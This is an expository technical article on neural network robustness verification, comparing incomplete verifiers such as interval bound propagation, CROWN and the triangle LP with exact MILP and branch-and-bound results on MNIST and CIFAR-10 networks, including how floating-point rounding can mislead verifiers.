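# How loose are cheap robustness certificates? Incomplete neural network verifiers measured against exact answers

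## Exact and incomplete proofs of robustness

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network classifies a particular input correctly and will still do so after any small change to that input. Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet enough to make the network answer wrongly, often with high confidence. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because there are too many possible changes to try. A verifier is a program that reasons about all of these changes at once. Exact verifiers can settle every input given enough time, but they may take very long. Incomplete verifiers use approximations to prove some inputs robust quickly, and leave the rest undecided. An undecided input may be vulnerable, or it may be robust but the approximation too crude to prove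 it. Where an exact verifier can finish, its results can be used to count the robust inputs that an incomplete verifier missed.

### Robustness as a minimum margin

Most of the measurements concern ReLU classifiers. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to each result. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score, or logit, per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The usual attacker may change an image x into any image x′ whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. These images form the l-infinity ball of radius ε around x, which is a box because each pixel varies within its own interval.

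Let t be the true class. The margin at x′ is the true logit minus its strongest rival:

m(x′) = f_t(x′) − max over i ≠ t of f_i(x′)

The network is robust at x exactly when the minimum of m over the ball is positive. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness in essentially this way, but uses the predicted class instead of the true one, which makes no difference for a correctly classified image. If the minimum is negative, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. Any positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to prove robustness, so it is possible to certify a network with little computation, without finding the exact minimum.

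Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network that one can check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. One hidden ReLU receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives −x₁ − x₂, and the output is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Adding 5 turns this into a margin:

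m = 5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

Only one of the two units can be on at a time, so their outputs sum to |x₁ + x₂|, which is at most 4. The minimum margin is therefore 5 − 4 = 1, and the property holds. Interval arithmetic, the simplest of the incomplete methods, uses only the fact that each unit's output lies between 0 and 4. It gives a lower bound of 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which is correct but too low to prove the property.

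### Soundness, completeness and the three accuracies

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it returns either a proof or an adversarial example for every input. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the toy network shows. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain the difference using the set of all outputs that the network can produce on the ball. A complete verifier uses that exact set, while an incomplete one uses a larger set that encloses it. If the larger set contains no misclassification, neither does the true set, so the input is robust. If the larger set does contain one, the network may never be able to produce that output, so the verifier has to leave the input undecided. A complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some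 inputs undecided, but giving it more time helps.

Attacks give an upper bound on the minimum margin. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the ball, often a random one, and computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) changes with each pixel. It then takes a small step that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the edge, and repeats. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used attacks of this sort to train networks on the adversarial examples found instead of the original images. If PGD finds an adversarial example, the result is conclusive, since anyone can run the network on that image. If it finds none, one may still exist, and a search with more steps or restarts might find it.

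For a test set, these ideas give three percentages. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a given verifier proves robust, exact robust accuracy is the share that the network really does classify correctly throughout the ball, and empirical robust accuracy is the share on which a given attack finds no adversarial example. For any sound verifier and any attack,

certified accuracy ≤ exact robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

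The argument goes image by image. Every image that a sound verifier certifies is robust, so the certified images are a subset of the robust ones. A robust image has no adversarial example in its ball for any attack to find, so the robust images are in turn a subset of those that survive the attack. (An image that the network gets wrong without any change counts against all three.)

Tjeng and colleagues report all three numbers for one network. It has two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained with PGD to classify MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their exact verifier settled all 10,000 test images and found a robust accuracy of 90.26%. Accuracy under the PGD attack was 90.97%, so the attack missed existing adversarial examples for 71 images. The best earlier certificates, from an incomplete method, covered 84.59% of the images. That method left 567 robust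 images uncertified, which measures its looseness on this network.

The ordering depends on soundness, and a verifier that is sound on paper may not be quite sound when it runs. Many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic, but networks run in finite precision, so different software can classify an input very close to the decision boundary differently. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tightened their checks on counterexamples for this reason. Their tally of incorrect results, which also counts missing counterexamples, includes eight of the thirteen tools, though the winning tool has only one such result.

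### From a binary variable to a triangle

The minimum margin is hard to compute because the ReLU has a kink. For a unit with input z and output y = max(z, 0), the verifier first computes bounds l ≤ z ≤ u that hold over the whole ball. If l ≥ 0, then y = z everywhere in the ball, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0 everywhere. In both cases the unit is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and the verifier has to allow for both y = z and y = 0. A loose bound can make a unit count as unstable even if its input never drops below zero in the ball. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute quick interval bounds first, then compute slower, tighter ones only for units where the quick bounds don't settle the sign of z.

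An unstable unit has an exact description in terms of linear constraints and one binary variable a, which records the phase:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

With a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0. Since y ≥ 0, this forces y = 0, and y ≥ z then gives z ≤ 0. With a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. The constraints therefore allow exactly the two branches of the ReLU. Combining such constraints for every unstable unit with linear equations for everything else gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its minimum over all rival classes is the exact minimum margin.

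Now let a take any value between 0 and 1. The third constraint requires a ≥ y/u. The fourth, after division by the negative number l, requires a ≤ 1 + (y − z)/l. A suitable a exists exactly when the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, and rearranging that condition removes a altogether:

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. The MILP is now an ordinary linear program, the triangle LP, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. But the triangle also contains points that no ReLU produces. With l = −4 and u = 4, as in the toy network, it allows an output of 2 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

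In the toy network, this does not loosen the bound. With s = x₁ + x₂, the two outputs are at most (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2. Their sum is therefore at most 4, and the triangle LP finds the exact minimum margin of 1. The LP is rarely exact on larger networks.

### Branch and bound, and what exactness costs

Exact verifiers eliminate the relaxation's error by splitting the problem into cases, and Bunel and colleagues showed that several older methods are versions of one scheme, branch and bound. The verifier first finds a quick-to-compute lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and y = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and y = 0, then bounds each with one fewer ReLU to approximate. It discards any subproblem with a positive bound, splits the others further, and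 stops if it finds a point with a negative margin, which is an adversarial example. In the toy network one split is enough. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the second unit is off and the margin is 5 − (x₁ + x₂), which is at least 1, and the other half is symmetric. A verifier can split the input box instead, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as inefficient for high-dimensional inputs such as images. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, the subproblem is a linear program with an exact answer, so the procedure is complete, but N unstable units have up to 2^N combinations of phases.

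That growth probably cannot be avoided in general. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in the *Reluplex* proof and repaired them. The original argument for membership in NP was that one can guess a counterexample and check it, but a real-valued input may take unboundedly many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive and check the guess with a linear program. To prove hardness, they encode Boolean formulas as networks, using a small gadget that outputs zero only if its input is exactly 0 or 1, and they show that the problem is hard even for a single layer. The NP-complete problem is deciding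 whether a counterexample exists. Proving robustness is the complement of this problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard for two-layer networks.

The number of unstable units is a better guide to how long exact verification takes on a given network than these worst cases are. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, on MNIST at ε = 0.1. The one trained against a certificate's bound had 121 unstable units per image on average, and exact verification took 3.5 seconds. The other, trained on PGD examples, had 546, and verification took 136 seconds. A network with ten times as many ReLUs (48,064), also trained against a certificate's bound, had only 312 unstable units and took 46 seconds.

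Exact answers still take a lot of computation in 2026, even for networks trained to be easy to certify. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, attempted 10,000 test images on each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on between 1.32% and 14.33% of the images, depending on the network. The 14.33% was for a wide CIFAR-10 network (small colour photographs in ten classes) at ε = 2/255, on which the tool certified 60.28% of the images. That network's exact robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

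### Three families of cheap bounds

Most lower bounds in use, alone or inside branch and bound, belong to three families. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a separate interval for every unit, layer by layer, and takes little more computation than running the network on an image. Linear relaxation, as in CROWN and DeepPoly, replaces each unstable ReLU with one linear upper and one linear lower bound and passes these through the network. Bunel and colleagues report that computing one such bound takes as much work as one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients in training), though the verifier also needs bounds for the hidden units. The triangle LP keeps the whole triangle for every unstable unit and calls a solver. It is the tightest of the three and by far the slowest. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years for their experiments with it on ReLU networks.

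The 2026 competition offers a rough comparison between a fast bound alone and the same kind of bound inside a search. An entry called SuperSimple ran PGD, then CROWN and an optimised version of CROWN, and stopped if neither succeeded. In the main track, it proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to linear relaxation, proved 1,982. The comparison is unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a GPU and the proposers of some image benchmarks had removed the instances that plain CROWN could already prove.

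## How the gap is measured

The competition figures for SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN compare how many properties each tool proved, so they don't measure how many true properties the incomplete verifier missed. Measuring that requires running the incomplete verifier and an exact verifier on the same network, test inputs and radius, with the exact verifier deciding as many of the inputs as possible. Both must also search the same set of images. Tjeng and colleagues exclude perturbed images with pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, so a black pixel can only get brighter, which halves its interval. An incomplete verifier that ignores this limit may certify fewer images for a reason unrelated to how it approximates ReLUs.

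### Four measures

The certificate gap is exact robust accuracy minus certified accuracy, in percentage points. Many papers report errors instead of accuracies, and certified error minus robust error gives the same number. Dividing the gap by exact robust accuracy gives the missed share, the fraction of robust inputs that the verifier fails to certify. A gap of 10 points means that the verifier misses one in nine robust inputs if 90% of all inputs are robust, but half of them if only 20% are.

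The margin gap and the radius ratio describe a single input. The margin gap is the exact minimum margin minus the verifier's lower bound on it. The radius ratio is the largest radius at which the verifier certifies the input, divided by the input's minimal adversarial distortion, the distance to its nearest adversarial example. A ratio of 1 means that the verifier loses nothing on that input. Tjeng and colleagues compute the distortion directly, by having the MILP minimise the distance to a misclassified image. They note that an exact verifier that works at one fixed radius can find the same number by binary search. (Propagation tightness, which compares the exact output box with the one from interval arithmetic, involves no verdict at all.)

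These measures can disagree, as a toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows. Its margin is 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. If each input varies between −r and r, the exact minimum margin is 5 − 2r. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 5 − 4r because it allows both units to reach 2r at once.

| Radius r | Exact minimum margin | Interval bound | Margin gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | robust, certified |
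| 2 | 1 | −3 | 4 | robust, missed |
| 3 | −1 | −7 | 6 | not robust |

The margin gap grows steadily with the radius, but it prevents certification only in the middle row. At radius 1 the true margin is larger than the gap, and at radius 3 no valid certificate exists. Interval arithmetic certifies every radius below 1.25, while the true margin reaches zero at 2.5, so the radius ratio is 0.5.

The effect of a loose bound on a test set therefore depends on the inputs' minimal distortions. Suppose a verifier has a radius ratio of 0.5 on every input. At a test radius of ε, it fails to certify the robust inputs whose minimal distortion is between ε and 2ε. If every robust input has a minimal distortion above 2ε, the certificate gap is zero, however loose the margin bounds are, but if they are all below 2ε, the verifier certifies none of them.

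Margin gaps also have arbitrary units. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten makes every margin and margin gap ten times larger, but doesn't change any prediction or minimal distortion. Margin gaps can be used to compare two verifiers on the same network, but comparing them across networks means little unless the networks' logits have similar scales.

Tjeng and colleagues in effect measured a radius ratio on small MNIST networks with 20 units per hidden layer and no training for robustness. Averaged over 100 images, the largest l-infinity radius that any of the incomplete methods certified was less than half the exact minimal distortion. In their illustration, a network robust at ε = 0.1 would be verifiable only at 0.05. These were distortions towards a chosen wrong class, so they can be larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial example of any class. The result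 also doesn't give a certificate gap, which depends on how many images have distortions in the range that the incomplete method cannot certify.

### Three networks

The certificate gap can be calculated from error rates alone, and Tjeng and colleagues report these for a range of networks. Three of their MNIST networks, shown in the table below, illustrate the calculation and two ways it can go wrong. The certified error for each network comes from the best earlier incomplete method. The gaps, the missed shares and the 27.09% upper limit in the last row are calculated from the published error rates.

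| Network and radius | Certified error | Exact error | PGD error | Gap if PGD replaces the exact answer | Certificate gap | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-MLP_B, ε = 0.1 | 15.41% | 9.74% | 9.03% | 6.38 points | 5.67 points | 6.3% |
| LP_d-CNN_B, ε = 0.3 | 41.98% | 24.12–24.19% | 19.70% | 22.28 points | 17.79–17.86 points | 23.5% |
| SDP_d-MLP_A, ε = 0.1 | 34.77% | 14.36–27.09% | 11.51% | 23.26 points | 7.68–20.41 points | 10.5–23.8% |

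On the PGD-trained network Adv-MLP_B, the incomplete method failed to certify 567 robust images out of 10,000 test images, a gap of 5.67 percentage points. Since 90.26% of the test images are robust, the method missed 5.67/90.26, or 6.3%, of the robust images.

The network misclassifies 402 images without any change to them. It classifies another 1,139 correctly, but the certificates leave their robustness undecided. Of these, 567 are robust and 572 are not (arithmetic), so an undecided image on this network was about as likely to be robust as vulnerable.

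### An attack in place of the exact answer

When exact verification is too slow, researchers can estimate the gap by subtracting certified accuracy from empirical robust accuracy. This estimate equals the true gap plus the share of images on which an adversarial example exists but the attack misses it. If the certificates are sound, the estimate can therefore overstate the gap but not understate it.

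On Adv-MLP_B, PGD overstates the gap by 0.71 points. The overstatement is much larger on LP_d-CNN_B, a convolutional network trained against a certificate's bound derived from the dual of a linear program (a companion problem whose solutions bound the original one). At ε = 0.3, the gap measured with PGD is 22.28 points. With the exact verifier, it is between 17.79 and 17.86 points, a range because seven images remain unsettled. PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 442 images, which makes its gap about a quarter too large (calculated from these figures).

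Tjeng and colleagues took four networks trained for different radii and sorted the vulnerable images by minimal distortion. PGD with one random start did very well when the nearest adversarial example was close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. They explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which its steps lead to an adversarial example. There are probably few such points when the nearest adversarial example is close to the edge of the ball. More random starts should therefore help, but the number of remaining misses cannot be known without an exact verifier. These results also suggest that training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the attacker's radius could make it look more robust than it is.

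### Timeouts turn the gap into an interval

When an exact verifier runs out of time on some images, the true error lies between the share of images found vulnerable and the share that are either vulnerable or unsettled. This range is wide for SDP_d-MLP_A, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, of which almost 298 are unstable on average. The network was trained and certified with a semidefinite relaxation (SDP), an incomplete method that optimises over matrices. Tjeng and colleagues limited the MILP solver to 1,200 seconds per image, and it ran out of time on 1,645 images. The MILP results alone therefore put the true error between 14.36% and 30.81%. The certified error is 34.77%, so the gap is between 3.96 and 20.41 percentage points.

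The SDP method certified 372 of the images on which the MILP solver timed out, which raises the lower end of the gap. A proof from either method shows that an image is robust, so the upper limit on the true error falls by 3.72 points, to 27.09%, and the gap is between 7.68 and 20.41 points. Counting images gives the same range. The MILP solver proved 6,919 images robust, the SDP method proved 6,523, and both proved 6,151. The 768 images that only the MILP solver proved make up the lower end of the gap. Another 1,273 images have neither a proof nor an adversarial example, and if all of them are robust, the gap reaches its upper end. All of this is arithmetic on the published figures, and the correction requires knowing which images each method certified as well as the totals.

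The width of the interval depends on both the solver and the network. Tjeng and colleagues ran the same verifier with three MILP solvers on a smaller convolutional network, LP_d-CNN_A, at ε = 0.1. With the commercial solver Gurobi, the verifier settled every image and found a robust error of 4.38%. With the open-source solvers, the error lay between 4.30% and 4.82% for Cbc and between 3.50% and 7.30% for GLPK. The best earlier incomplete certificates showed that the error was at most 5.82%, which is inside the GLPK interval, so the GLPK result alone couldn't rule out a gap of zero.

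Researchers can also make the network easier to verify, but they then measure a different network. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of SDP_d-MLP_A's first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The new network's true error lies between 15.03% and 18.26%. This range is far narrower than the original network's, but the original network's error may lie outside it.

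### What "exact" means

The exact verifier's answers, treated so far as the truth, can be wrong because MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. Two studies used these rounding errors to build cases in which a network misbehaves on inputs that an exact verifier had declared safe.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, altered the network to include a unit that computes ω − ω + 1 for a very large number ω. The network adds the 1 last and gets the correct value, 1, but a solver may add the terms in a different order. In double precision (about 16 significant digits), ω + 1 rounds back to ω if ω is large enough, and subtracting ω then gives 0. The solver therefore treats the unit as always off, although it switches on when the network runs.

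They used this unit as a hidden switch in LP_d-CNN_A. When the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network changes its predicted digit to the next one. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can always trigger the switch. The altered network's true robust error is 100%, but Tjeng and colleagues' verifier returned 4.38%, the same as for the unaltered network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, altered the images rather than the network's weights. They darkened each image until the same verifier could only just certify it, then looked for the point in the ball where the margin was smallest. From there they tried tiny random changes to make the running network give a wrong answer. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing the network's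 convolutions. This isn't an error rate for ordinary test images, because they had deliberately moved every image to the edge of robustness.

The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bound gives it a safety margin here, because it can certify an image only if the image is some way inside the robust region. This suggests that rounding errors will tend to inflate the measured gap. If the exact verifier wrongly certifies a borderline image as robust, the incomplete verifier will probably have left it undecided, so the image is counted as a robust one it missed. A false adversarial example is easier to catch, by running the network on it. CROWN's safety margin is not always enough, however, as Jia and Rinard also built a network with specially chosen weights that CROWN wrongly certified.

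Jia and Rinard reject the approach of verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the numerical error is smaller than that margin. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that exact computation isn't enough either. It describes the network computed with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results, sometimes in an order that varies from run to run. They know of no verifier whose proofs hold for deployed networks in such conditions. "Exact robust accuracy" therefore refers to the real-number network, and in practice to a floating-point solver's answer about it.

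The stricter counterexample checks in the 2026 competition address the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and in principle both could be right. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they compute the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that works only if the output is allowed an error of up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for errors in the verifiers themselves, using 26 networks trained to contain 206 planted counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier is unsound if it declares any of these inputs safe.

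Rounding appears to have little effect on networks that nobody designed to mislead a verifier. Zombori and colleagues made random changes to the weights of the unaltered LP_d-CNN_A and verified it again. Relative changes of up to one part in a million did not change the verdict on any test image. Changes of up to one part in a thousand moved the robust error from 4.38% to 4.37%, a net difference of one image in 10,000. This check covers one network and one verifier, and it tests whether the answer is stable, not whether it is correct. Still, rounding is very unlikely to explain the 567 missed images on Adv-MLP_B, though it could easily explain a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 points, which is only one or two images.

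Gaps of a few tenths of a point are probably too large to be caused by rounding, but they are subject to sampling error when used to predict how a verifier will do on new images. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample, the gap of 5.67 points has a calculated standard error of about 0.23 points. In a sample of 100 images, each image accounts for one percentage point.

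## Where interval and linear bounds lose precision

Rounding aside, a certificate gap comes from the approximations that make a verifier cheap. A network with three hidden units is enough to show where each method approximates. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₃ = ReLU(x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

Let the margin be c − y for some constant c. An upper bound on y then gives a lower bound on the margin, and a verifier certifies the input if its upper bound on y is below c.

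The exact maximum of y is 1. If x₁ ≥ 0 and |x₂| ≤ x₁, then h₁ and h₂ are both on and add up to 2x₁, so y = 2x₁ − x₁ = x₁. If x₁ ≥ 0 and |x₂| > x₁, only one of them is on, with output x₁ + |x₂|, so y = x₁ + |x₂| − x₁ = |x₂|. If x₁ < 0, h₃ is off and at most one of h₁ and h₂ is on, with output |x₂| − |x₁|. In every case y lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1, for example, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

### Intervals, one layer at a time

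The intervals that IBP computes for one layer together form a box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius ρ when they pass the box through an affine layer, the step that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds constants b:

μ′ = Wμ + b,  ρ′ = |W|ρ

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value, because in the worst case each input moves in whichever direction pushes the unit furthest. The unit's new interval runs from μ′ − ρ′ to μ′ + ρ′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two endpoints gives the endpoints of the output interval. An affine layer takes two matrix multiplications with centres and radii, instead of the four needed with endpoints alone.

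In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The weights for the three hidden units are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), so their pre-activations have radii 2, 2 and 1 and lie in [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, the intervals are [0, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output layer adds the first two and subtracts the third, so IBP gives y an upper bound of 2 + 2 − 0 = 4 and a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

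Each hidden unit's interval is exact on its own, since x₁ + x₂ reaches both −2 and 2. Precision is lost when the output layer combines the intervals. For y to equal 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2 and h₃ would have to be 0. But h₁ is 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, h₂ is 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, and h₃ is 0 only when x₁ ≤ 0. No input meets all three conditions, but the box contains no information about which units move together, so IBP has to allow for all three values at once.

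The pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) stays inside a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), which covers half the area of the square that the two intervals describe. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of error geometric loss in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. It occurs when the verifier encloses the values that a layer's units can take together in a larger, simpler set.

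This loss also occurs without ReLUs. Adding x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ gives 2x₁, which is at most 2, but adding their intervals gives an upper limit of 4. The x₂ terms cancel in the exact sum, but the interval calculation takes absolute values of the coefficients, which removes the minus sign that makes them cancel.

Gowal and colleagues avoid one instance of this error by merging the last layer with the margin. Suppose the true class has the logit c + h₁ and its rival has 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃, so the margin is c − y. Bounding the logits separately gives at least c for the true class and at most 4 + 2 − 0 = 6 for the rival. The resulting margin bound, c − 6, uses h₁ = 0 in one logit and h₁ = 2 in the other. Subtracting one logit's weights from the other's before bounding leaves a single h₁ with weight −1, and the bound improves to c − 4. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General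 Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, recommends the same step for linear relaxation. This step removes the error only from the final layer, so the bounds still ignore how units within each hidden layer depend on one another.

### Two lines and a backward pass

Linear relaxation keeps many of those connections because it bounds each unit by a linear function of its input instead of by two numbers. For an unstable ReLU, with input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the bounds are

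αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the LP. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that these lower lines are equally tight in the sense that none lies above another over the whole interval. A steeper line is closer to the ReLU where z is positive and farther from it where z is negative.

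The verifier then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on y, it replaces each hidden unit that has a positive weight by its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight by its lower line. (For a lower bound on y, it does the opposite.) In the example, h₁ and h₂ have l = −2 and u = 2, so their upper lines are

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,  h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

and the lower line for h₃ is αx₁. Substituting these gives

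y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 − αx₁ = 2 + (1 − α)x₁

The second input cancels, as it does in the real network. In a deeper network, the verifier writes each of these inputs as a weighted sum of the previous layer's units, adds up the weights that reach the same unit by different routes, and chooses that unit's line by the sign of the total. It repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. The affine layers add no error, so the bound is exact if every ReLU is stable, while IBP is usually loose even then.

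What remains is the maximum of a linear function a·x + d over the ball of radius ε around the image x₀. For the l-infinity ball, each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its coefficient's sign, so the maximum is

a·x₀ + d + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

In the example, x₀ = 0, ε = 1, d = 2, and the only non-zero coefficient is 1 − α, so the upper bound is 3 − α. A slope of α = 0 gives 3, which is one less than the IBP bound, and α = 1 gives 2.

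### Which slope to use

Fast-Lin, the method in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), uses the oldest of these rules. It makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope α = u/(u − l). For h₃, whose input lies between −1 and 1, the slope is 1/2 and the bound on y is 2.5. Salman and colleagues list DeepZ and Neurify as verifiers that use the same parallel lines.

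CROWN instead sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. The reason is the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which consists of two triangles, one on each side of zero:

area = (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at one of the two ends, depending on whether u or |l| is larger. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, also uses whichever slope, 0 or 1, minimises the area. On h₃ the two slopes tie because u = |l| = 1. CROWN's rule then uses slope 1 and gives the bound 2, but slope 0 would give the same area and a bound of 3.

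The area rule chooses each unit's slope without accounting for how the rest of the network uses that unit's output. This can loosen the final bound, as a slight change to the example shows. If x₁ can only rise to 0.9 instead of 1, then h₃ has u < |l|, so CROWN switches its slope to 0. The upper lines for h₁ and h₂ become a little lower, but the bound on y rises from 2 to about 2.83, even though the new box lies entirely inside the old one. Keeping the slope at 1 would have given a bound of about 1.97.

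Still, the rule does better than parallel lines on average. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest radius each method could certify, averaged over 100 test images with randomly chosen wrong classes. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer, the average l-infinity radius was 0.00134 for Fast-Lin and 0.00169 for CROWN, a gain of 26%, while the average time rose from 9 to 17 seconds. On a four-layer MNIST network, the gain was 21%. No exact verifier could handle networks of that size, so these figures don't show how far either method's radii fell below the exact values. On some very small networks, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were two to three times smaller than the exact distortions computed by the verifier Reluplex.

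*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed rule with a search for good slopes, an approach now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can compute how the final bound changes with each slope and adjust the slopes in small steps to tighten it. If a step takes a slope outside this range, the verifier moves it back to the nearest endpoint, as PGD does with pixels. The verifier can stop after any step and still have a valid bound. In the example the bound is 3 − α, so each step raises α until it reaches 1. Each step requires another full backward pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no steps.

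The search also allows different slopes for different bounds. For a lower bound on y, the verifier needs lower lines for h₁ and h₂ and an upper line for h₃. If both lower lines have slope α, the result is

y ≥ (2α − 1/2)x₁ − 1/2

CROWN's rule for ties sets α = 1, which gives a bound of −2. This is looser than the IBP bound of −1, because a line of slope 1 allows an output of −2 from a unit whose output is never below 0. A slope of 0 gives −1, and the best slope, 1/4, gives −1/2. The true minimum is 0. Linear relaxation can therefore be looser than IBP. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, guards against this by computing both methods' bounds for a unit and keeping the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound.

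### What the triangle adds

The triangle LP has the same upper line as linear relaxation but keeps both lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, where linear relaxation has to settle on a single line between them. In the example, h₃ must be at least 0 and at least x₁ at the same time. Adding the upper lines for h₁ and h₂ again gives 2 + x₁, so

y ≤ 2 + x₁ − max(0, x₁)

The right-hand side is 2 for positive x₁ and 2 + x₁, which is lower, for negative x₁, so the triangle LP's upper bound is 2. The LP gets this result because it uses the tighter of the two linear bounds on h₃ at every point. The bound with slope 0 is exact when x₁ is negative but loose when it is positive, and the reverse is true for slope 1.

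Slope 1 also gives 2, which follows from how the slopes relate to the LP. A lower line with slope α is a weighted average of the triangle's two lower edges, with weight α on the edge y ≥ z and 1 − α on the edge y ≥ 0. Xu and colleagues, citing Salman and colleagues, explain that choosing the slopes amounts to choosing variables in the dual of the LP. Linear relaxation therefore reaches the LP's answer when it uses the best slopes and the same bounds l and u as the LP for every hidden unit. The best slope can lie between 0 and 1. For example, when x₁ stops at 0.9, the LP gives about 1.95, and linear relaxation reaches the same value at a slope of about 0.97.

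The LP reaches its maximum at, for example, x₁ = x₂ = 0, with h₁ = h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0. In the real network, all three units output 0 at that input. Each triangle separately allows an output of 1 for an input of 0, and no constraint in the LP links the triangle for h₁ to the one for h₂. Every method that relaxes each unit separately has this limit.

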